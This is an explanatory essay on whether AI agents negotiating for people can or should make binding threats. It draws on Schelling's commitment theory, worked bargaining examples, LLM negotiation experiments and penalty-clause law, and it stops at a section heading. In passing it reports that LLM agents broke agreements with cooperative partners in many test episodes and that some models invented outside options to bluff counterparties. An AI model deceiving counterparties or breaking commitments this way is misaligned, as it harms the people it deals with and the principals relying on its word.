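# Legitimate uses of binding threats by AI agents that represent people

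## What is a binding threat, and how could an AI agent make one?

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built on a large language model (LLM), that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Most agents work only with documents and software, but some now deal with other people. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives examples of products already in use: Pine AI disputes bills and subscriptions by phone, Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses about prices, and 11x.ai runs outbound sales. A procurement agent that negotiates with a vendor for its company also deals with other people.

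People who negotiate for others sometimes threaten to leave, sue or take their business elsewhere. An AI agent can easily state such threats, but getting the other side to believe them is harder. The theory of that problem goes back to the 1950s.

### Threats and commitments

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished two things that people ordinarily call threats. A firm that announces it will cut its price if a competitor does is normally describing what it would want to do in that case anyway, so the announcement only informs the competitor of the firm's incentives. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents of wages has no reason to want the strike, either before management answers or afterwards, when it would hurt both sides. But the union has a reason to bind itself to the strike in advance, because it won't have to strike if the threat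 works.

An action like that strike is a costly response: it hurts the other side and leaves the one who takes it worse off than not taking it. This comparison counts only the deal at hand, not any penalty the threatener has arranged for himself. A binding threat is an announced costly response that the agent will carry out if its condition comes true, even though it would then be better not to. A threat is credible when the other side believes it because carrying it out is either in the speaker's interest or no longer a choice. A commitment is an arrangement that prevents or penalises acting otherwise later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition for AI systems: an actor commits itself when going back on a course of action would be impossible or would leave it much worse off.

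Schelling illustrated commitment with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He can say that he will go no higher, but the seller knows that he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Suppose he now makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. He would now refuse to pay more, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet. Schelling described such tactics as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to their shared economics prize, notes that commitments that are easy to undo will not bring large concessions.

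The essay became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) reports that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited the book with first pointing out how much it matters whether a party can make firm commitments.

### Why the seller does not believe a bare announcement

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are negotiating a supply contract. If they agree, they have a gain of 100 to divide. If they do not, the best the buyer can get is 20 and the best the seller can get is 30. These are the parties' outside options, which negotiators call BATNAs, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Together they form the disagreement point. Neither side gains by accepting less than its outside option, so a deal should leave the buyer with between 20 and 70.

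The buyer also places other orders with this seller. If the negotiation fails, the buyer could move them to a rival, which would cost the buyer 5 and the seller 25.

| Outcome | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Deal | *x* | 100 − *x* |
| No deal, orders stay | 20 | 30 |
| No deal, orders move | 15 | 5 |

Now the buyer's agent demands 80 and threatens to move the buyer's orders if the seller refuses. A seller who believed the threat would accept, because a share of 20 is better than a fallback of 5. But the seller can see that once it refuses and the negotiation is over, the buyer will get 20 by leaving the orders where they are and only 15 by moving them, so the buyer will leave them. The seller's fallback is therefore still 30, and it rejects the offer of 20.

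Nash equilibrium, the standard test of whether each side's plan is the best reply to the other's, does not rule out the threat. If the seller expects the buyer to move its orders, the seller does best by giving in. If the seller gives in, the buyer never has to move them, so planning to do so does not leave it worse off. Selten's stricter test, subgame perfection, requires each plan to remain the best one at every point the game could reach, including just after a refusal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that this eliminates many equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out.

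All this assumes that the seller knows the buyer's costs. If the rival might be cheaper, moving the orders might save the buyer money, so the seller has some reason to worry. The buyer's threat to move would then be either a bluff or information, depending on whether the rival is in fact cheaper, and neither is a binding threat. Increasing the damage to the seller would not make the threat more credible, because the buyer would still be giving up 5 for nothing.

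To make the threat binding, the buyer has to remove the option of leaving the orders in place, or attach a penalty of more than 5 to it. The commitment must also be conditional on the seller's refusal to concede, because the seller would have no reason to concede if the buyer had already moved the orders or was bound to move them anyway.

### How an agent could bind itself

An AI agent can make a binding threat in at least five ways. In each case, the seller must be able to check the arrangement before answering. Schelling said that making a commitment the other side cannot see needlessly gives up flexibility.

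The simplest way to make a binding threat is to give the agent instructions that nobody can change during the negotiation. In Schelling's example, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000, and then cannot meet again for several months. The principal of an AI agent could likewise fix the agent's instructions, give it control of the purchase orders, and lock both until the matter is settled. Firms may already be doing something similar without intending to. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests, as a conjecture to test, that limits on the number of bargaining rounds and automatic checks that block unprofitable deals could act as commitments. The seller has to verify what the instructions are, that the agent will follow them, and that nobody can amend them in time. It also has to verify that the principal cannot bypass the agent, because locking the software does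 little if the purchasing manager can move the orders back the next morning.

Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement in carrying out a threat, because after a refusal both sides will look for a way out of it. An instruction to move all orders if no contract exists at noon on Friday gives them no such way out, unlike an instruction to "respond firmly if the seller is unreasonable".

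Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract between principal and agent can sometimes work as a commitment even when outsiders, such as the seller, cannot observe it. It cannot do so if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent. An AI agent that simply adopts its principal's aims seems close to this unfavourable case, so its principal should not expect secret instructions to work well as a commitment.

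A more ambitious method is to let the other side read the agent's whole policy. Open-source game theory studies players who each submit a program that receives the other's source code as input. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) takes its central definition from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. A program can be written to cooperate if and only if it can verify that the other will. It can also contain the rule "if there is no deal that gives the buyer 80, move the orders". The definition also allows programs that ignore the other's code, so the seller could submit one that always refuses a share below 50.

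Reading code reliably has proved difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Methods for analysing the opponent's code were so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may change this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), LLM agents wrote programs that parsed the opponent's code and adapted to it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players instead write their strategies in prose, and an LLM interprets them. Still, Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had not yet found practical applications.

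If the seller can't read the policy, it might test it by running the same program many times on different inputs. The tests would have to include the case where talks have failed and the agent must spend 5 of its principal's money for no benefit.

Whether the seller reads the buyer's program or tests it, the seller must know that the program it examined is the one that will act. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that a player may modify code after the other side has inspected it. They describe a partial remedy called a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can give outsiders cryptographic proof of which code is running inside. Researchers have demonstrated several attacks on such hardware, for instance through the timing of its memory cache. The proof also doesn't show that the code controls the buyer's orders.

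Money in escrow works like the bet on the house. The buyer deposits a sum with a third party and loses it if the negotiation fails and the buyer doesn't move the orders. With a deposit of 10, leaving the orders in place yields 20 − 10 = 10, while moving them yields 15, so the buyer will move them. Any deposit above 5 is enough. The seller must verify that the money is there, that the third party can tell whether the orders have moved, and that it won't return the deposit if they haven't.

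Schelling thought such arrangements were weaker than they look on that last point. If the buyer carries out the threat, the holder of the deposit gets nothing, so the holder would gain by accepting, say, 3 to release the buyer, who would end up with 17 instead of 15. The seller, with 25 at stake, could also pay for the release. Schelling noted that the buyer could spread the bet over so many people that bringing them all into the talks would cost too much, or could use an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

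Schelling observed that the legal "right" to be sued is really the power to make a promise, since nobody would lend to a firm that could not be sued. A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who may waive it. A contract with the seller therefore can't make a threat against the seller binding, because the seller would gladly waive it. The buyer would need a contract with someone else, such as the seller's rival. It could agree to give the rival the orders if the present talks fail, and to pay damages of 10 if it doesn't. Because the rival wants the orders, it would be harder to buy off than the holder of a bet.

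An AI agent's signature does little to bind it without enforcement. Sajja, Zimmermann, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had pairs of LLM agents negotiate a catering supply contract and then perform it over several simulated weeks, with no court to appeal to. The agents breached their agreements against cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes. Direct instructions or institutional incentives reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but also significantly reduced earnings. These agents were breaking promises, but an agent that has made a threat faces the same temptation when the other side refuses its demand and carrying out the threat would cost it money. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) explores contracts enforced by an outside authority as a remedy for this lack of credible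 commitment between LLM agents.

Enforcement may still fail if the parties can rewrite the contract. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied a case in which one side invests first and the other can then demand better terms. An option contract that had raised investment in an experiment with people did not protect the investor when both parties were LLM agents and could renegotiate. A suitably priced option that excluded renegotiation protected the investment in every game, but the parties need a way to commit to not renegotiating. So the seller in the example must check that a court would enforce the contract with the rival, that the agent had authority to sign it, that the buyer could pay the damages, and that no side agreement cancels them.

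Finally, reputation can make a threat binding without any document. A buyer who expects many more negotiations may gain more than 5 later by moving the orders now, because other sellers learn to take it seriously. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more effectively than a private citizen can, because it has a reputation to maintain for later claims. A company whose AI agent negotiates for thousands of customers could be in much the same position. But both the initial demand and the final outcome have to become known, and the seller must be able to connect the agent it faces with a record, which is hard when a deployer can create and delete agents at will. Hammond and colleagues suggest unique agent identifiers as a basis for reputation systems. They add that a reputation for carrying out threats that also hurt the threatener is hard to build,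 since the threatener has to bear those losses and escape punishment for the threats it carries out.

### What a blanket incapacity would remove

The same means of commitment can support a promise or an extortion attempt, which is one reason to consider building agents without some of them. Four uses, however, have at least a claim to be legitimate:

- A walk-away position is a set of terms below which the agent will end the negotiation.
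- A penalty clause is a contract term, which both sides accept in advance, that makes the one who breaches pay or forfeit a fixed sum.
- Enforcement of a right means threatening to sue, or to take some similar step, over something that the other side already owes.
- Defensive deterrence is a commitment to respond to an attack or a breach, which a party makes in order to keep what it already has.

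A blanket incapacity is a design under which an AI agent cannot bind itself to any costly response, whatever its purpose. The buyer's agent could not lock in the instruction to move the orders, post the deposit or sign the contract with the rival. It also could not gain a reputation for such moves, since it would never make one. It could still refuse any share below 20, pass on a rival's better offer, and bind itself to deliver goods or pay for them. If the other side breached, it could respond in whatever way then served its principal best. Sajja and colleagues define a model contractor of exactly this type, which needs no binding threat because it complies as long as its counterparty does and switches to its own best response once it observes a violation.

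A rule against blackmail would cover different cases from a blanket inability to make binding threats. Blackmail is, roughly, a demand for payment in return for keeping a damaging secret, and it does not always depend on a commitment. If a newspaper would buy the secret, the blackmailer would profit from publication, so his threat is credible without a commitment. An agent unable to make binding threats could still make that threat unless another rule stopped it. A threat to switch suppliers, on the other hand, is ordinary commercial pressure that a rule against blackmail would normally allow, but the agent could not commit itself to carrying it out at a loss.

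A ban on threatening language would not prevent binding threats. The buyer's agent could comply with the ban and still make one by politely sending the seller a copy of its signed contract with the rival. The ban would also prohibit menacing language from an agent that could not bind itself, even though a seller who knew how that agent was built would have no reason to improve its offer.

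## Does a credible walk-away position need a binding commitment?

Negotiators use "walking away" for two different decisions. One is leaving a deal that is worse than the outside option. In the supply negotiation above, the buyer can get 20 without a deal, so it does better by leaving if the seller's last offer would give it only 15. The buyer's threat to leave at anything below 20 is self-enforcing, because a seller who knows the buyer's position will believe it without any lock, deposit or reputation to back it up. The limit of 20 corresponds to the buyer's reservation price, the highest price at which it still prefers the deal to its outside option.

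Suppose instead that the buyer announces that it will leave unless it gets 60, and the seller offers 45. If the buyer left, it would get 20 instead of 45, and the seller would get 30 instead of 55. The seller has no reason to expect the buyer to leave, because the buyer would lose 25 by doing so. To make the demand credible, the buyer would have to bind itself. It could post a deposit of 40 that it forfeits if it accepts less than 60. Even an offer of 59 would then be worth only 19 to it, less than the 20 it would get by leaving. A seller who could verify the deposit would give in, because 40 is better than 30. But the seller could post a deposit too. If both sides have bound themselves to insist on 60, they can't reach a deal, because their demands add up to 120. They end up with 20 and 30 instead of 100 between them.

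Refusing an offer is a smaller step than ending the talks. A buyer that turns down 45 and asks for 55 keeps the talks open, which is in its interest if it expects the next offer to improve by enough to outweigh the delay. An agent that cannot bind itself can still bargain this way as long as doing so is in its interest. It makes a binding threat only if it has announced that it will end the talks over an offer of, say, 59, and will actually do so.

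The seller rarely knows the buyer's outside option for certain. The buyer could claim to have 40 elsewhere, and the seller might believe it. A buyer who has a written quote from a rival supplier can show it, which informs the seller without committing the buyer to anything. A buyer with a poor outside option will prefer to keep it private, since a seller who knows that the figure is 20 may offer 21. Some talks will fail only because of missing information. A seller who wrongly guesses that the buyer has only 10 elsewhere may stop at 15, and the buyer will leave even though both would have gained from a deal at 50. A failed negotiation is therefore not in itself evidence that anyone made a binding threat.

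### When an outside option changes the split

Because the buyer can leave, it won't accept any deal that gives it less than 20. Bargaining theory has two answers to the question of whether being able to leave also affects where the parties settle between 20 and 70.

On the first, both sides take their outside options as given and split the rest equally. The outside options add up to 50, which leaves 50 of the 100 to share. Each side gets its outside option plus 25, so the buyer gets 45 and the seller 55. This is the solution John Nash proposed in 1950, applied to a sum of money that the parties can divide as they like.

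The second answer comes from following the talks move by move. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers, and delay makes a deal worth less to both. If they are equally patient and lose little with each round of delay, they split the gain about evenly. Suppose either side can also leave instead of answering an offer. The buyer would get 20 by leaving and about 50 by staying, so it will stay. The seller has no reason to offer more to prevent a departure that will not happen. The same reasoning applies to the seller's outside option of 30, so the split remains 50 to 50.

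An outside option of 60 changes this, because the buyer would now rather leave than take half. The seller has to offer 60 to keep the buyer, but has no reason to offer more. If the parties instead equally divided the gain over their outside options, they would have only 10 to share, and the buyer would get 65. The table gives the results for three values of the buyer's outside option, with the seller's fixed at 30.

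| Buyer's outside option | Equal division of the gain over outside options | Outside option matters only if it beats an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | buyer 45, seller 55 | buyer 50, seller 50 |
| 45 | buyer 57.5, seller 42.5 | buyer 50, seller 50 |
| 60 | buyer 65, seller 35 | buyer 60, seller 40 |

Which answer is right depends on how the talks can end. If another customer might buy the seller's remaining stock at any moment, both parties risk being forced to take their outside options. The party with the worse outside option has more to fear from this, so it concedes more, and the first answer applies. If the talks end only when someone chooses to leave, the second applies.

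Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the two predictions in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Pairs of people took turns making offers over a sum of money that shrank with delay, and one of them could leave for a fixed payment, whose size the researchers varied. The second answer predicted the agreements better than the first. People left only by choice, as in the situation the second answer describes, so the result does not rule out the first answer for markets where deals can fall through by accident.

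On either answer, the buyer gets its share without binding itself to anything. It can also improve its position without a commitment, by finding a better supplier. Raising its outside option from 20 to 60 would gain it 20 on the first answer and 10 on the second.

### Do LLM agents refuse bad deals?

A self-enforcing limit helps only an agent that recognises and rejects offers beyond it. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that LLMs will do this: their training rewards fluent and agreeable text, while a negotiator has to keep to a number under pressure. Citing earlier studies, they write that leading models accept deals at a loss and fail to leave when no good deal exists. In their own tests, they found much less of this behaviour.

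The experiment consisted of 15,000 negotiations among five models: DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. Each side had a private reservation price and could quit for a payoff of zero. For 200 of the products, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side with a loss. Buyers accepted a loss in at most 0.4 per cent of these cases, while the rate for sellers ranged from zero for o3 to 2.3 per cent for GPT-4.1.

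A strong opponent made a difference. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 per cent of the hopeless cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. The prompt told every agent to calculate its payoff before deciding and forbade losses. The tournament therefore measured how well agents keep to a given limit, not whether they would set a sensible one themselves.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated a supply contract with a copy of themselves. All were instructed to reject a loss, and a profitable deal was always available, but the weaker models accepted losses far more often. At least one side accepted an expected loss in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between copies of the three oldest models. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. GPT-4o-mini's rate was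 36.2 per cent.

Most of these failures look like errors of calculation. In 109 of the 138 bad contracts, buyers agreed to pay more than the revenue they could expect, and in the other 29, sellers agreed to a price below their costs. An automatic profit check would have caught these contracts. If the firm would make zero profit without a deal, a check that blocks losses just makes the agent do what the firm would want anyway, so it is not a commitment to a response that would hurt the firm.

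*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of 13 agents bargained over a price 1,800 times with a simulated opponent whose decisions followed fixed formulas. In a third of the episodes, no deal could benefit both sides. Twelve agents never made a deal in those episodes, and the thirteenth, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so once in 600. Avoiding a bad deal is a weaker achievement than walking away, however, because an agent can also do it by talking until the rounds run out. The agents differed in how often they recognised that no deal was possible and ended the talks themselves.

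More complicated contracts make the limit harder to keep. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted negotiation exercises from business school courses, some over a single price and others over several terms of a job offer or a licence. To choose models for the main tests, the researchers had 232 models play an exercise in which every possible deal broke a hard condition of one side or the other. Only 149 walked away in all six attempts. The 13 models eventually chosen respected their outside options in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, but these models had mostly passed such tests already.

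The errors occurred mainly when there were several terms to value. GPT-4.1 never accepted less than its outside option when it bargained over price alone. With several terms, it kept to that limit in 96.8 per cent of cases, and in 89.6 per cent when the researchers added private planning steps meant to help it. It calculated the value of its deals correctly only about one time in twenty, so when it accepted too little, the cause may often have been a miscalculation.

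### Do they make use of a good outside option?

An agent may refuse deals worse than its outside option and still fail to use that option to get better terms. Most of the studies above cannot show this, because they set the payoff from leaving at zero. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied that payoff. They had four small OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) bargain with copies of themselves over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. In the basic version, people had settled at a median price of $230,000. Six further versions gave one or both sides a better or worse outside option and more or less time.

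The models mostly did not respond to these differences. When the prompts included details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-nano settled at a median of $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was strong. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in both cases. With o4-mini, the price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the buyer was strong, so each side did worse when it had the advantage.

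Ignoring an outside option is not always a mistake. If the second answer above is right, a buyer whose outside option is worth 45 can expect no more than one whose option is worth 20, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring the difference. But neither answer explains why a stronger buyer should pay more. The experiment changed outside options and time pressure together, so it cannot separate their effects. The human results cover only the basic version. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models from one company are weak evidence for that.

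Some agents invented outside options. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini did this 7 per cent of the time in the basic version, compared with 3 per cent for people. Zhu and colleagues observed that several models lied more often when price was the only issue, and suggest that persuasion then depends on claims the other side cannot check, such as a quote from somebody else. A false quote is a bluff and binds nobody, so making all agents unable to bind themselves would not prevent it. That inability would also make negotiating harder for honest agents, since sellers who have heard many false quotes will discount the true ones.

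Agents can also settle too early. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It conceded on average 67 per cent of its remaining surplus in each round and finished sooner than the other buyers. When it made a deal, it got 24.3 per cent of the gain, compared with 47.2 per cent for o3. Despite these concessions, it closed only 86.4 per cent of the deals that could have benefited both sides, the lowest rate of the five models, while o3 closed 98 per cent. With only five models, it is hard to say which habit caused which result. But no agent could bind itself, so o3 achieved its better results through ordinary bargaining.

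The same is true of the only one of these studies in which an agent negotiated with people. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 buy a property from business students at the end of a negotiation course, using only messages to persuade them. GPT-5 got 60.3 per cent of the gain over the two sides' outside options. It was always the buyer, so the role may account for some of its lead. In a job negotiation with several terms and randomly assigned roles, GPT-5 got 46.2 per cent, which did not differ statistically significantly from the students' share.

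Teaching a model to hold out can also make it miss deals that would benefit both sides. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, in two stages. In the first, the models imitated negotiations by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The 14B model became a much more selective seller. When a deal could benefit both sides, the rate at which it reached one with GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3 to 49.3 per cent.

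That model behaved much like a buyer who insists on 60 without being able to prove it. After this training, sellers got 51 to 68 per cent of the gain when they made a sale, depending on the price level. Even 68 per cent on half the deals is only about 34 per cent of the available gain. Before the training, the model got 39.4 per cent on nearly every deal, or about 38 per cent overall.

The second stage rewarded the models for their share of the gain. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99 per cent, and its share fell back to 40.2 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which gave zero for the share of the gain both when a model sensibly left and when it made a deal at a loss, so the models had no reason to prefer leaving to a bad deal. The smaller model sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 0.5 per cent of hopeless cases after the first stage and in 4 per cent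 after the second. Against o3-mini, which it had not trained against, the rate after the second stage was 6.5 per cent. An explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation price might correct this, because it would teach the agent to leave at 19 without ever requiring it to leave at 59.

A principal can also make its agent hold out longer by changing how much the agent values later payoffs. The prompts in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* gave each side a discount factor, the weight to put on a payoff one round later. Buyers got 70.9 per cent of the gain when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2 per cent when the factors were reversed. Patience accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the split.

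The discount factor in an agent's prompt need not match its principal's actual one. An agent told to be more patient than its principal will turn down offers that the principal would rather take, which is a mild form of commitment by delegation. But in the experiment, both agents knew both discount factors for certain. A real seller would have only the buyer's word for how patient the buyer is, so the advantage of patience would probably be smaller.

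### What a blanket incapacity would take away

A buyer's agent that could never bind itself could still reject an offer of 19, since it would get 20 by leaving, and it could turn down 45 in the hope of 50. But it could not convince the seller that it would leave over an offer of 59. It would therefore lose the chance of getting 60 or more instead of 45 or 50, but it would also avoid the deadlock that occurs when both sides have bound themselves. If only the seller could bind itself, and it insisted on 60, the agent would have to accept 40, because that is still better than 20.

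None of the five studies gave agents a way to bind themselves, so their results can't be used to estimate this loss for real systems. They do show that agents differ widely even without one. Among the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, those that closed at least 97 per cent of the worthwhile deals took between 52 and 69 per cent of the gain. For many principals, choosing a better negotiator could matter as much as being able to make a binding commitment.

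A firm limit set by the principal is a binding threat when it would sometimes make the agent leave at a loss, the seller knows of it, and nobody will change it in time. A principal who tells its agent to accept nothing below 20 has not made a binding threat, however strictly the software enforces the limit, because leaving at 19 is in the principal's interest. A limit of 60 will sometimes make the agent leave at a loss, but if the seller never hears of it, it is still not a threat and will mostly just lose deals. If the agent can get its principal's permission to take 55, the limit is a bargaining position. Schelling's board of directors, which cannot meet to raise its agent's limit, makes a binding threat if a higher price would still have been worth paying.

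By the same test, many ordinary fixed prices are binding threats. Suppose a company sells a software subscription for $60, and serving one more customer costs it almost nothing. If its sales agent refuses an offer of $50, the company loses nearly $50 and the customer goes without the software. The company has a good reason to refuse, since other customers would soon ask for the same discount, but the definition of a costly response counts only the deal at hand. A blanket incapacity to make binding threats, applied literally, would force the agent to accept any offer above cost that it could not improve on, and it is hard to imagine a shop using such an agent. A workable version would have to exempt prices that a seller offers to everyone.

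Principals also set limits to protect themselves from their own agents' mistakes. A buyer who has seen agents miscalculate may add a margin for error and forbid any deal worth less than 30 to it, although its outside option is worth only 20. When the agent refuses a deal worth 29, the seller cannot tell whether the limit is a precaution, a tactic or the buyer's true reservation price. To find out, a regulator or developer would need to know the buyer's outside option, which negotiators have good reason to keep private.

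The principal could keep this protection without the commitment if the agent had to refer any offer beyond its limit to a person before walking away. A seller who offers 29 would then know that the offer will reach somebody who prefers 29 to 20. The arrangement takes up some of the time that the principal hoped to save by using an agent, and it fails if nobody answers before the offer expires.

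## Why would anyone want an agent that can agree to penalty clauses?

A commitment can also make a promise believable. Suppose a seller asks for payment in advance. The goods are worth 40 to the buyer, the price is 30, and the seller could get 15 for them elsewhere. The sale would leave the buyer 10 better off and the seller 15 better off. But once the seller has the 30, it could keep the money and sell the goods to someone else for another 15, leaving the buyer 40 worse off than if the goods had arrived. If a court would make the seller pay only 10, because the evidence is poor and the seller is abroad, the seller still gains 5 by breaking the contract. A buyer who expects this will not pay in advance, and both sides lose the sale.

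A penalty clause can make the deal work. The seller deposits 20 with a third party, and if the goods do not arrive, the buyer receives the deposit instead of damages. Breaking the contract would now bring the seller 15 but cost it 20, so the seller does better by delivering and getting its deposit back. In effect, the buyer threatens the seller with the loss of 20. The seller accepts this threat in advance because the buyer would not otherwise believe its promise to deliver.

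A seller whose deliveries fail by accident one time in ten will lose 2 on average from the deposit, which it can afford on a sale that brings it 15. A less reliable seller will lose more and has more reason to refuse the clause, so a seller's willingness to accept it also gives the buyer some evidence that the seller is reliable.

### When the penalty is too high

Suppose that after the buyer has paid, a rival customer offers 60 for the same goods. The goods are worth only 40 to the buyer, so selling to the rival would create 20 more in total value. The table shows, for four levels of penalty, how much the seller would gain by breaking the contract and how much of the buyer's loss of 40 the penalty would leave uncovered.

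| Seller pays on breach | Seller's gain if the goods fetch 15 elsewhere | Seller's gain if they fetch 60 | Buyer's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| 20 | −5 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | −25 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | −55 | −10 | none (gains 30) |

Suppose a seller could earn 60 more by breaking a contract to take a rival buyer's order, and the breach would cost the original buyer 40. With a penalty of 40, the seller would take the rival's order, compensate the original buyer in full and keep 20. Economists call this an efficient breach. A penalty of 70 would prevent it, because the seller would lose 10 by taking the order.

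*A theory of efficient penalty* contrasts this objection with the general view in economics that courts should fully enforce whatever rational parties expressly agree to. The parties can often avoid the problem themselves by renegotiating. The seller could offer the buyer 50 for a release from the contract, which would leave both 10 better off than delivery would. This option does not weaken the penalty when a breach would be wasteful. If the goods would fetch only 15 elsewhere, the seller would pay at most 15 for a release, but the buyer would want at least 40.

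But talks about a release can fail, especially if the two sides disagree about what the rival has offered. A high penalty may also tempt the buyer to obstruct the delivery, for example by refusing to unload the lorry. With a penalty of 70, the buyer is 30 better off if the seller fails than if it delivers.

### How much will a court enforce?

Lawyers use "penalty" more narrowly than economists do. In English and American law, a penalty is a sum so large that courts will not enforce it. Lawyers normally call an enforceable sum liquidated damages.

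The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Limited v Beavis* (2015), which decided two appeals. Mr Makdessi had agreed to sell Cavendish a controlling stake in the holding company of the largest advertising and marketing group in the Middle East. If he competed with the business afterwards, he would lose the unpaid instalments of the price and have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. Mr Beavis was a motorist who had parked in a retail car park in Chelmsford. New Law Journal's *Bad news on parking from Supreme Court* (2015) reports that he objected to an £85 charge for exceeding a two-hour limit.

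Both men lost. As UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* summarises the test, a clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion" to any legitimate interest that the other party has in performance. Davies and Curtain (2015) explain that this interest may go beyond compensation. Calling a clause a deterrent does not help show that it is a penalty. This is a change of emphasis, since the rule traditionally applied to clauses meant to deter, as Solicitors Journal's *The doctrine of penalties survives* points out. The article quotes two of the judges, who describe the rule as an "ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice which has not weathered well".

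The English test applies only to secondary obligations, which arise when someone breaks a contract. According to the barristers' chambers Blackstone Chambers, the court treated the clauses in Mr Makdessi's contract as primary obligations, one adjusting the price and the other giving Cavendish an option to buy. Whether the test applies therefore depends a lot on how the contract is drafted. The buyer in the example could pay 10 in advance and 20 on delivery, without any clause about breach. A seller that sold the goods elsewhere would then end up with 10 + 15 = 25, instead of the 30 it would get by delivering. If the buyer paid the full price in advance and the seller forfeited a deposit of 20 by selling elsewhere, the seller would also end up with 30 + 15 − 20 = 25.

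American courts pay more attention to the size of the loss. Many follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. Section 356 allows the parties to fix damages only at an amount that is reasonable given the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it (reproduced in Trans-Lex's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*). The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) notes that the drafters revised the rule in 1979 to match section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales statute that nearly all American states have adopted. Section 2-718 also covers deposits that a seller or buyer keeps after a breach, as *Sales and Leases Outline* explains, so the parties cannot avoid the rule by handing over the money first.

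The deposit of 20 would probably pass either test, since it is only half of the buyer's loss. A sum of 70 is riskier, because an American court could refuse to enforce it unless the parties had reasonably expected a loss larger than 40. An English court would also consider the buyer's other interests in getting the goods, and might accept 70.

Judges in civil-law countries can usually reduce an excessive penalty instead of striking it out. The French Civil Code lets a judge lower a penalty that is manifestly excessive or raise one that is derisory. German judges can also reduce a penalty, but generally not one that a merchant promised in the course of business. Reduction also weakens the commitment. If the seller expects a judge to lower the 70 to 50, it will break the contract to take the rival's order of 60.

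None of these rules depends on a person having negotiated the clause. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because software formed it without human review. The software's actions count as those of the person who uses it to make contracts, unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure for attributing them. A seller whose agent accepts a deposit of 20 therefore can't avoid the consequences by blaming the agent.

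The Model Law also covers unexpected actions by an agent. If the agent agrees to a deposit of 2,000 instead, the buyer can't rely on that term if the seller could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew or should have known this. A sum of 70 would be harder to dispute on this ground, because some sellers agree to such terms. The Model Law leaves excessive penalties to each country's contract law, and it applies only in countries that have enacted it.

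### When the money moves before a judge looks

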